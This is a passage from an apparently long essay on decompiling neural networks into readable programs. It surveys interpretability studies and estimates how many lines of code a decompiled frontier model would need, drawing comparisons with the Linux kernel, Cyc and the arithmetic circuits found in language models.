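Huang and colleagues trained every network on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 150. For eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, they found networks that still worked on the longer inputs, and all of those they tried to decompile gave short programs. None of the networks that failed on longer inputs gave short programs. The pattern was weaker for the 17 formal languages. Networks for 14 of them worked on longer inputs, and 9 of those 14 could be decompiled. Networks for the other three languages failed on longer inputs and could not be decompiled.

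A natural explanation is that a network that has learned a general rule can apply it to longer inputs, and the rule can be written as a short program. Many separate shortcuts would not carry over to longer inputs and would take a longer program to write out. The researchers had expected something like this from earlier theoretical work on RASP.

Coping with longer inputs and decompiling don't always go together. The five formal-language networks that coped with longer inputs but didn't decompile all scored 100 percent on those inputs. They failed to decompile because a constant divisor couldn't reproduce what layer normalisation was doing. They may well follow a simple rule that this decompiler can't express. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting weights. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten coped with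 longer inputs but only seven decompiled. For the three shuffled votes, none coped but two decompiled.

The researchers also chose networks in a way that made success more likely. For each task, they trained networks with all 108 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and heads, and kept the one that did best on longer inputs. Someone auditing a frontier model has to work with the model as it is.

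The most worrying result for such an auditor comes from six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. They might have followed a clean rule on short inputs and become erratic only beyond 50 tokens, so Huang and colleagues decompiled them again, requiring the programs to match only the short inputs. This time the method found programs for three of the six. It still found no short program for the other three, even though they did what their developers had trained them to do almost without error.

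### Networks built to become code

Earlier researchers made the problem easier by changing the network. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that let each one be converted directly into Python. On the tasks they tried, these networks did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. The researchers could then debug the code with standard tools to find out why a network made mistakes, which a readable program should allow.

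The constraints made training harder. Friedman and colleagues found that the networks did poorly on longer inputs and often missed short solutions. For many tasks, they could write a perfect program of the required kind by hand, but training didn't find it. They also asked whether code is easier to understand than a network once the programs get larger, since tracing where information goes in a program isn't the same as understanding the program.

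Lai-Dang and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained further kinds of modified transformer that are easier to turn into code. Michaud and colleagues (2024) extracted Python for 32 of 62 tasks from small recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. Huang and colleagues added a method for transformers that had ordinary training and no special design. A frontier model could also be redesigned to suit a decompiler, but only if the redesign reduced performance only a little, which nobody has shown for models anywhere near that size.

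### Python stand-ins for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied language models with ordinary training: GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, the largest of which has about 3 billion weights. They also studied BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions. They recorded where each attention head attended as the model processed simple children's stories, and gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. Working from this summary rather than the model's weights, Claude wrote a Python function that took only the text of a sentence and predicted where the head would attend. After seeing the function's best and worst predictions, Claude could revise it once.

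This produced a library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, and cost about $150. According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 1,000 programs are enough for the three models other than BERT. Programs often fitted heads they were not written for. For 96 percent of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was written for a different head.

To score a program, Hayes and colleagues measured how much its predicted attention overlaps with the real attention. They took the smaller and the larger of the two values for each pair of tokens, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head puts 80 percent of its attention on the first word of a sentence and 20 percent on the previous word, while the program puts all of it on the first word. The smaller values add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 67 percent. With the best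 program for each head, the average overlap was 79 percent in Llama-3B. The paper gives two averages for GPT-2, 69 and 61 percent, and two for TinyLlama, 74 and 67 percent.

Overlap doesn't show whether a program can replace a head, so the researchers also swapped programs for heads in the models. They measured the damage with perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. When programs replaced the best-matched 25 percent of heads, perplexity on the stories rose by as little as 16 percent on average, which is like that probability falling to one in 11.6. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced.

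These numbers make the programs look better than they are, because many heads do very little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing the same heads with programs did. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same scores until about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half of those in GPT-2 had been deleted or replaced. Many of the best-matched heads just attend to the first token, which a short program can easily imitate.

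The programs did capture some of the heads' behavior, though. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did, at every level the researchers tested. Programs of the wrong type, such as a grammatical one for a head that attends to the first token, raised it by more than 1,000 percent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so a newer model with a larger budget could probably write better programs.

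Even a perfect set of these programs would leave most of the model unread. They predict which tokens a head attends to, but they don't replace the weights that determine what it copies from those tokens, or any of the hidden layers. In GPT-3, the weights that determine where heads attend make up only about a sixth of the total. The programs also may not follow the same steps as the model. A head late in the network works from vectors that earlier layers computed, while its Python replacement works from the raw text. Claude could also use spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammar parser is itself a small neural network, so a readable line of Python may call another model that nobody has decompiled.

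### Explanations in words

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace a hidden layer instead. They first trained a wider substitute for the layer, with only a few neurons active at a time, because such neurons are easier to describe. One language model wrote a short description of what each neuron responded to. Another used the descriptions and the text to estimate how active each neuron should be. These estimates replaced the neurons' real activations.

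The model's loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) was about as high with the estimates as when Paulo and Belrose set the substitute layer's whole output to zero. They got a similar result when they used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations that pass from one layer to the next. The descriptions barely helped the model in either case, and they concluded that explanations need more detail.

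A description such as "responds to legal language" may be true and still leave out how strongly the neuron responds to a given contract, or that it ignores the word "court" in an article about tennis. Readers may not notice these omissions because the description sounds complete. This is a strong argument for code, which has to produce a number for every input, so its omissions are easy to test. The omissions also suggest that accurate code for a hidden layer would be much longer than the one-line descriptions people usually give neurons.

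In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a tool that would automatically explain in words what several layers compute together. The tool is still a work in progress and builds on a method from Anthropic that puts a model's activations into words.

### From one task to a whole model

Pruning worked so well on the letter-counting network because nearly all of the 16 million lines in its exact translation were irrelevant to counting letters, the network's only task, so the optimiser could cut them. The more subjects a language model's program has to cover, the less of it the optimiser can cut, because a path that does nothing in a sentence about cooking may be essential in one about tax law.

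Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data includes so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They are more hopeful about parts of a model. The mechanism in the seven-line copying program also occurs in real language models, where researchers call it an induction head, so some pieces of a frontier model's code might be just as short.

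The matrices would grow as well. The sorting network had a vocabulary of about 150 numbers, so a matrix comparing each number with every other was small enough to print. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the same kind of matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, about 20 times the number of weights in the smallest GPT-2. The translation makes variables readable by using tokens and positions as the rows and columns, but with a large vocabulary this takes far more space than the network's own compressed form.

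Replacing part of a model is also easier than replacing all of it, because the rest of the model still supplies correct inputs. If programs replaced every part, each would receive the errors of those before it. If each further quarter of the attention heads raised perplexity by the same 16 percent as the first, replacing all of them would raise it by 81 percent. The real figure would almost certainly be higher, since Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, and the hidden layers would still need to be replaced.

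## Estimating the length of the program

Nobody has decompiled a whole language model, so the length of the resulting program has to be estimated. All the arithmetic here is illustrative. It starts from Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, and scales up to a trillion weights. Qwen3-32B is no longer near the frontier, but its design is public. Partimus' *Qwen3-32B* lists 32.8 billion weights, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 64 layers with 64 attention heads in each. Each layer also has 25,600 hidden neurons, and each token's vector has 5,120 numbers.

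The estimates also depend on how much information a line of code carries. Suppose a line has 40 characters. Code is repetitive, and a reader can often guess the next character, so suppose each character carries only one or two bits. A line then carries 40 to 80 bits.

### As many bytes as the weights

The simplest guess is that an explanation of a network will be about as big as the network. *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) proposes a research agenda for explaining networks with sparse autoencoders. In the comments, a researcher named Ryan argued that a full explanation probably can't be much smaller than the network. A 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or 10 million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable.

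At two bytes per weight, 10 terabytes is 5 trillion weights, and some current models may be about that large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they could recall. It put GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion weights and Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion, though either figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

The files that Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published for Qwen3-32B take up 65.5 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. A program of that size would have 1.6 billion lines of 40 characters. At the same two bytes per weight, a program the size of a trillion-weight model would have 50 billion lines.

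A counting argument suggests that the program would be long. Suppose training could have produced any of 2<sup>*b*</sup> networks, all of which behave differently. Each needs its own program, but there are fewer than 2<sup>*b*</sup> programs shorter than *b* bits, so some of the networks need programs at least *b* bits long. Fewer than one in a thousand could have a program more than ten bits shorter than *b*. This limit applies to any decompiler. But the argument counts only differences in behaviour, and a file of weights may contain many bits that don't affect it.

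Ryan guessed that using human concepts might make the manual 100 times shorter, presumably because a program written for people doesn't have to explain what a city or a verb is. That would leave 16 million lines for Qwen3-32B and 500 million for a model with a trillion weights. Ryan also suggested that nobody would need to write out the whole manual, because a tool could produce each part when someone asked for it.

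Another commenter, Erik, pointed out that anyone willing to give up accuracy for a shorter program could train a smaller network instead. This suggests judging a short program by whether it matches the original model better than a small network of the same size would.

Sharkey disagreed, because an explanation has to cover how the network behaves on its data, and a record of that behavior is much longer than the network. In a smaller but equally capable network, each weight would encode more, so explaining the network would take as much work. On this view, a good explanation could be longer than the weights, as it was for the network whose program needed a matrix of 64 million entries.

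For some purposes, a small part of the explanation may be enough. Sharkey said that checking a model for deception might involve only 0.0001 percent of the network, which would be ten of the 10 million books, though somebody would still have to find those ten.

### Bits stored in each weight

Two teams have measured how much information a weight can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A computer picked each person's details at random from lists of known length: 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. The information in one biography, leaving out the name, is therefore

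log<sub>2</sub>(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same figure. If a program stored each person as one row of a table, each row would hold about as much information as the line of code assumed above.

A model that has learned nothing about a person can only guess, and its loss on the details is 47.6 bits. A model that knows everything about the person has a loss of zero. The difference between 47.6 and the actual loss is what the model has learned. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, write the total per weight in a form equivalent to

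capacity = *N* × [(log<sub>2</sub> *N*<sub>0</sub> − name loss) + (47.6 − detail loss)] ÷ *P*

where *N* is the number of people, *N*<sub>0</sub> the number of possible names (160 million in Allen-Zhu and Li's data), *P* the number of weights, and both losses are in bits per person. Their own lists differ slightly, so their biographies don't come to exactly 47.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight when a model had seen each fact 1,000 times in training. This held for models of many shapes and sizes, even those without hidden layers. With 100 exposures, GPT-2-style models stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, stored about 1.3 times less per weight.

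Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The strings had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of strings until the amount memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

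Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 may come from the difference in method. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn the wording of the biographies, which didn't count towards their total, whereas the random strings contained nothing else to learn.

At 2 bits per weight, Qwen3-32B can hold about 66 billion bits. If each line of code holds 40 to 80 bits, that is 0.8 to 1.6 billion lines. A model with a trillion weights would come to 25 to 50 billion lines. At 3.6 bits per weight, the ranges rise to 1.5 to 3 billion lines for Qwen3-32B and 45 to 90 billion for the trillion-weight model.

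These numbers are close to the estimate from file size, even though a weight takes up 16 bits in the file and seems to store only 2 to 4 bits of information. Text is inefficient by about the same factor, since a character usually takes up 8 bits but was assumed to carry only 1 or 2, so the two inefficiencies roughly cancel out.

Capacity is an upper limit, and a real model may not fill it with useful knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one part useful text to seven parts junk, with each useful fact appearing 100 times. It stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When they labelled the useful text, much as a web address labels a Wikipedia article, it stored half as much. They also estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Qwen3-32B has room for almost five times that amount,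 and a model with a trillion weights has room for more than 140 times.

Nobody knows what fills the rest of the space. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary web text and found that models memorised it until they were full, then began to replace the memorised details with general patterns. Frontier models train on far more text than they could memorise, so they are probably full too, with a mixture of details and patterns. If a few patterns account for much of the space, the program could be much shorter than these estimates.

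### Ten lines for each neuron

Counting the network's neurons gives a much lower estimate. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million in total. If each takes ten lines to describe, the program has 16 million lines, which is within the range people had in mind when they compared a decompiled model to the Linux kernel. Neurons are a reasonable unit to count. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from a sparse autoencoder's features.

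Here is roughly what ten lines could say, for an invented neuron like the one that responded to military bases:

```python
# invented example: 3 inputs and 3 outputs kept
signal = (0.9 * word_is_base
        + 0.7 * about_military
        - 0.6 * about_baseball)
if signal > 0.5:
    raise_chance("commander", signal)
    raise_chance("perimeter", signal)
    lower_chance("runner", signal)
```

This code has six connections, while a neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 weights, three for each number in the token's vector. At 2 bits per weight, the weights could hold about 31,000 bits, which would take 400 to 800 lines to write out. Ten lines hold 400 to 800 bits, or 1 to 3 percent of what the weights could hold.

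The short version leaves out thousands of weak connections and rounds the strengths of the rest. Each missing connection may matter little, but together they can determine which token the model outputs, especially when two tokens are almost equally likely. They may also store rarer facts. A neuron that responds mostly to military bases could slightly raise the probability of the name of a particular base in Greenland, and that connection would be among the first left out.

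The usual measurements may not reveal the loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained small models whose main weights could take only three values, and compared them with ordinary models of the same size. At 10 million weights, the restricted model's perplexity was 1.4 times the ordinary model's, but it stored less than a quarter as much. At 25 million, its perplexity was 1.6 times as high and it stored 9 percent as much. A decompiled program could likewise have a fairly good perplexity after losing most of the facts in the original.

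The estimate also leaves out the 4,096 attention heads, which hold nearly a fifth of the weights. At 100 lines per head, they would add only about 400,000 lines, but each 100-line program would have to replace almost 1.5 million weights.

The number of neurons is harder to extrapolate to a trillion-weight model, because larger models tend to have longer vectors and therefore more weights per neuron. At Qwen3-32B's ratio of neurons to weights, a trillion-weight model would have 50 million neurons, which would take 500 million lines. At GPT-3's ratio, it would have 27 million neurons, which would take 270 million lines.

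### What the feature counts add

Researchers could also count features instead of neurons, although the best-known counts date from 2024 and reflect the methods of the time more than the models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They thought this was probably orders of magnitude too few. For example, the model could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

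On the other hand, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 12 million of the 34 million features became active in a test on 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, and just 7 percent of them were inactive. When they replaced that layer's activations with the dictionary's version, GPT-4 kept 98.2 percent of its performance by one common measure. But its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even 16 million features for one layer left out a lot that the model used.

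Commenters on Robert AIZI's *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) tried to estimate the total number of features in a model. One thought it plausible that a model with 70 billion weights had memorised 6 billion bits. At 12 bits per feature, that makes 500 million features, though the commenter doubted that sparse autoencoders would work with so many. Others suggested counts of 67 million (the square of the length of the model's vectors) and 8.5 million (the number of weights divided by that length).

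The highest of these guesses is about 60 times the lowest, and even the highest may be too low. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a 70-billion-weight model could hold 140 billion bits, enough for almost 12 billion features at 12 bits each.

Scaling the 500-million-feature estimate by model size gives about 230 million features for Qwen3-32B. At one to ten lines per feature, the program would have 230 million to 2.3 billion lines. *Qwen 3 32B BatchTopK SAEs* (Karvonen, 2026) includes a dictionary of about 65,000 features for one of the model's layers. Dictionaries of that size for all 64 layers would have a much smaller total of about 4.2 million features, or 42 million lines at ten lines per feature.

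That is almost exactly the length of the Linux kernel, but the match means very little because researchers choose how many features a dictionary has before they train it. Choosing 16 million instead of 65,000 would make the program about 250 times longer without any change to the model. Until someone finds a size beyond which extra features add nothing, we can't use a feature count to determine how long the program has to be.

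### How long people would take to read it

A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour, a common rule of thumb for code inspection, and works 2,000 hours a year would read 400,000 lines a year. At that rate, one person would need a little over a century to read the Linux kernel, which has about 43 million lines. The table gives the same calculation for a model with a trillion weights.

| Basis of the estimate | Lines for Qwen3-32B | Lines for a trillion weights | Person-years to read the latter |
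|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of bytes as the weights | 1.6 billion | 50 billion | 125,000 |
| The same, made 100 times shorter by human concepts | 16 million | 500 million | 1,250 |
| 2 bits per weight | 0.8–1.6 billion | 25–50 billion | 62,500–125,000 |
| 3.6 bits per weight | 1.5–3 billion | 45–90 billion | 110,000–225,000 |
| Ten lines per neuron | 16 million | 270–500 million | 700–1,250 |
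| 500 million features per 70 billion weights, with 1–10 lines each | 0.23–2.3 billion | 7–70 billion | 18,000–180,000 |

Google's main code repository had about 2 billion lines in 2015, which is on the scale of the Qwen3-32B estimates. But Google's engineers wrote those lines over many years, and none of them has to read all of it. A program decompiled from a trillion-weight model, at 2 bits per weight, would be 12 to 25 times as long as that repository, and a thousand full-time reviewers would need 60 to 125 years to read it.

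The kernel was a much better comparison when Hubinger made it. The largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, has about 1.6 billion weights. At 2 bits per weight, everything it could store would fit in 39 to 78 million lines, and the kernel then had 20 to 40 million. Kimi K3 has 1,800 times as many weights as that GPT-2, while the kernel has at most roughly doubled in length.

Reading time may also grow faster than length. Applying the reviewing rate here means assuming that someone who reaches line 30 million still remembers, or can quickly look up, whatever that line depends on. It also means assuming that decompiled code is as easy to read as code that a programmer wrote, with a sensible name for every variable.

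### Separating facts from procedure

All of these estimates count every line equally, but people would read a table of birth dates less closely than the code that uses it. Li divides a model's weights into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and those that handle language. If most of the weights store facts, most of the program could be tables.

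Decompiling can't shorten facts much. Li gives the example of an institution's founding year. A reader can guess that it falls between 1500 and 2025, but can't work out the exact year by reasoning, so the program still needs about 9 bits to specify it. Procedures, however, can become more compact. According to research that Li cites, the number of weights a model needs to reach a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months, and a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight one from 2023 on reasoning tests.

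To see whether the same was happening to facts, Li asked models up to 1,400 questions about topics such as founding years and little-known computer scientists. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts had become compact as quickly as reasoning, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

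Li doesn't estimate what share of the weights each part takes up, and nobody seems to have measured it in a frontier model. The table below shows how much the program's estimated length depends on these shares, assuming 2 bits per weight and 40 to 80 bits per line.

| Share of stored information that is procedure | Lines of procedure in Qwen3-32B | Lines of procedure in a trillion-weight model | Person-years to read the latter |
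|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8–1.6 million | 25–50 million | 60–125 |
| 1% | 8–16 million | 250–500 million | 600–1,250 |
| 10% | 80–160 million | 2.5–5 billion | 6,000–12,500 |

Small models give a rough upper limit for some of these numbers. If a 7-billion-weight model can reason as well as a much larger one, a program for reasoning at that level needs at most 14 billion bits, or 175 to 350 million lines. That includes all the facts and grammar that the small model also stores, so the reasoning itself must take less. However, a frontier model can do far more than pass the reasoning tests of 2023. It may also solve the same problem by a longer procedure than a small model uses, and a faithful program would have to follow the frontier model's procedure.

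Facts and procedure are also hard to separate. "The plural of *ox* is *oxen*" is a fact about English, but in a program it would be a special case in the code that forms plurals. The program would also have to include habits that are neither facts about the world nor part of any sensible procedure, such as apologising more often to users who mention a doctor's appointment. If much of a model consists of narrow rules like these, the share that people need to read as code could be well above 1 percent.

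Setting the facts aside saves the most time for someone who wants to know how the model reasons. It is riskier for an auditor, because the fault could be a single altered row in a table of a billion drug doses, and that row's code would look the same as every other row's. Software can compare the rows with a trusted reference, but only for facts already written down elsewhere.

"Millions of lines" therefore fairly describes a decompiled Qwen3-32B if ten lines are enough for each neuron, or if people read only the procedure and it makes up about 1 percent of what the model stores. For a model with a trillion weights, the same assumptions give hundreds of millions of lines. Shrinking that program to the size of the kernel would require a procedure of about 0.1 percent, or descriptions of one or two lines per neuron. Paulo and Belrose found that descriptions about that short were hardly better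 than nothing when used to run part of a model. If the program must also contain all the knowledge stored in the model, "millions" is too low by a factor of a thousand or more.

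## Whether the special cases reduce to rules

The length estimates count everything a network can store, whether or not it follows a pattern. If a few general rules covered many of the special cases, the program could be much shorter. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott explain in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) why they doubt that any explanation of a frontier model could be both short and complete.

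### The argument from size

Their argument has four premises:

1. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes.
2. People can only work with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably make the model itself orders of magnitude smaller.
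4. Shortening an explanation removes the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where the risks are.

They conclude that an explanation short enough to understand will probably leave out what matters most for safety. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could spot a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

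This argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation, since a kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte and nobody has shrunk a model by anything like that much. It is much weaker against a long program, because the second premise no longer applies. Programmers look up the part of the Linux kernel they need instead of holding it all in short-term memory, so the kernel can be as long as its edge cases require.

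The third premise is also less troubling for a long program. A program of 16 million lines would take up about a hundredth of the space of Qwen3-32B's weights. A much smaller network might then be able to do the same work, which wouldn't be very surprising, since small models have caught up with much larger ones on reasoning within a few years. Code can also save space by defining a function once and calling it wherever it's needed. A transformer that needs the same operation in ten layers has to store it ten times, because each layer has its own weights.

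Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study the whole model instead of its parts, but it also suggests that a program could leave out some of the network. The fourth premise is harder to answer, because a program that keeps every edge case can be short only if most of those cases follow from rules.

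### Whether the complexity belongs to the task

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that neural networks are hard to read mainly because of what they have learned. Some AI safety researchers would like to replace them with a more readable kind of system, but the post argues that any other machine-learning model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would probably be no simpler. People write about everything, real and imagined, so a system needs to understand the whole world to predict their writing well. If this is right, decompiling a model could remove the difficulty caused by its matrices, but most of the difficulty would remain because it comes from what the model has learned.

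In the comments, one reader thought it extremely likely that some simpler model could predict text as well as GPT-4. Another agreed that no readable alternative was likely to work but said networks' overlapping features and confused representations make things worse. A third thought a language model's method for addition was probably far more complicated than the one people use.

One commenter imagined a huge team of skilled programmers writing ChatGPT by hand in Python. The program would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a syllable counter and a giant list of facts. If someone edited the list to say that penguins live in Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada. The program would be very long, but people could understand every part. The commenter left open whether it could ever be as capable as ChatGPT.

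### Thirty million assertions written by hand

The closest anyone has come to trying this is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in a form a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

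*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that people spent 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of these assertions by hand. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions and the cost at $200 million, or a little under $7 per assertion. At one line per assertion, Cyc would be about 70 percent as long as the Linux kernel.

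Cyc's developers tried hard to replace special cases with rules. If someone noted that two horses don't share a leg, a software tool helped them generalise this to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". They didn't generalise further because objects can share other things, such as an owner. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would have taken about 100 million statements. The developers instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a single rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. The rule needs the classification as data, but that takes roughly one entry per type instead of one per pair.

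Tens of millions of assertions remained after this generalising. Almost all were rules of thumb, because Cyc could look up ordinary facts elsewhere. Many rules had exceptions, and some exceptions had exceptions. For example, an animal has one head by default, but Cerberus and a few calves have more.

The number of specialised reasoning methods in Cyc also grew, from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. One was for quadratic equations, for example, and another was for balancing chemical equations. Cyc also had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any problem, but it was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off and relied on the specialised methods instead.

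Cyc could answer questions that nobody had prepared it for, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, and it could list every step and source behind an answer. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it once flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier. But Lenat had also predicted that Cyc would eventually learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments, which never happened. Liu considers the project a failure.

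Cyc's developers wrote and checked tens of millions of lines of readable common sense, but the result fell far short of what a language model can do. Cyc doesn't show how many lines would be enough. Its developers had to notice each piece of knowledge before they could write it down, whereas a decompiler would start from a network that already contained the knowledge. But after four decades of looking for generalisations, the team still had tens of millions of rules, so common sense probably doesn't reduce to a few thousand.

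### Many small rules for arithmetic

A general rule should be easier to find in arithmetic, because people already know one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers up to about 1,000, which the models handle each as a single token.

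To find which parts mattered, they ran a model on one problem but replaced one part's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the right answer less likely, the part was important. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and hidden layers in the second half of the network then compute the answer. These parts account for 96 percent of the model's performance on the problems, measured by how strongly the model favours the right answer.

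About 200 neurons in each of those hidden layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough, which makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Most respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them make 158 more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

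A computer program sorted 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons into types of pattern that the researchers had defined. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The researchers also studied Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training and found no sign that it had ever relied on a different method.

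A program can do ordinary subtraction in one line, `answer = a - b`. At ten lines per neuron, a faithful version of Llama's method would take 32,000 lines. A table of every answer would still be much longer, with about 500,000 entries for numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative results. So the network learned rules, but far more than the task requires.

Later work found more order among these rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of neurons, the modules of its title, produce the digits in different positions. This held for a wide range of models, including ones that treat a whole number as a single token. The neurons in each group may still follow many small rules, but ignoring carrying, they have only 100 pairs of digits to cover. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that removing the arithmetic neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but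 leaves many other abilities mostly intact.

### One algorithm for a whole table

Some small networks do learn a single clean algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. They found that the networks turn each number into an angle and add by rotating around a circle. For a clock with 113 hours, the algorithm looks like this in Python:

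```python
p = 113
scores = [0] * p
for k in key_frequencies:          # a handful of whole numbers
    w = 2 * pi * k / p
    cos_sum = cos(w*a) * cos(w*b) - sin(w*a) * sin(w*b)
    sin_sum = sin(w*a) * cos(w*b) + cos(w*a) * sin(w*b)
    for c in range(p):
        scores[c] += cos_sum * cos(w*c) + sin_sum * sin(w*c)
answer = scores.index(max(scores))
```

By the trigonometric identities, `cos_sum` is the cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*) and `sin_sum` is its sine. The last line of the inner loop adds cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the score of each possible answer *c*. This term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high, but they score lower at other frequencies, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the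 transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies.

These nine lines replace a table of 12,769 sums. The networks first memorised sums, then gradually built up the algorithm, and later lost the parts that did the memorising. Decompiling the same network would therefore produce a table early in training and a rule late in training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies the trained network uses, so two networks can give the same program with different constants.

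A rule can also be hard to recognise. Networks can learn modular multiplication as well, but when researchers analysed it in the same way as addition, they saw every frequency at once and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were using the wrong kind of analysis. The networks turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a 7-hour clock, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

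| Power of 3 | 3<sup>1</sup> | 3<sup>2</sup> | 3<sup>3</sup> | 3<sup>4</sup> | 3<sup>5</sup> | 3<sup>6</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on a 7-hour clock | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

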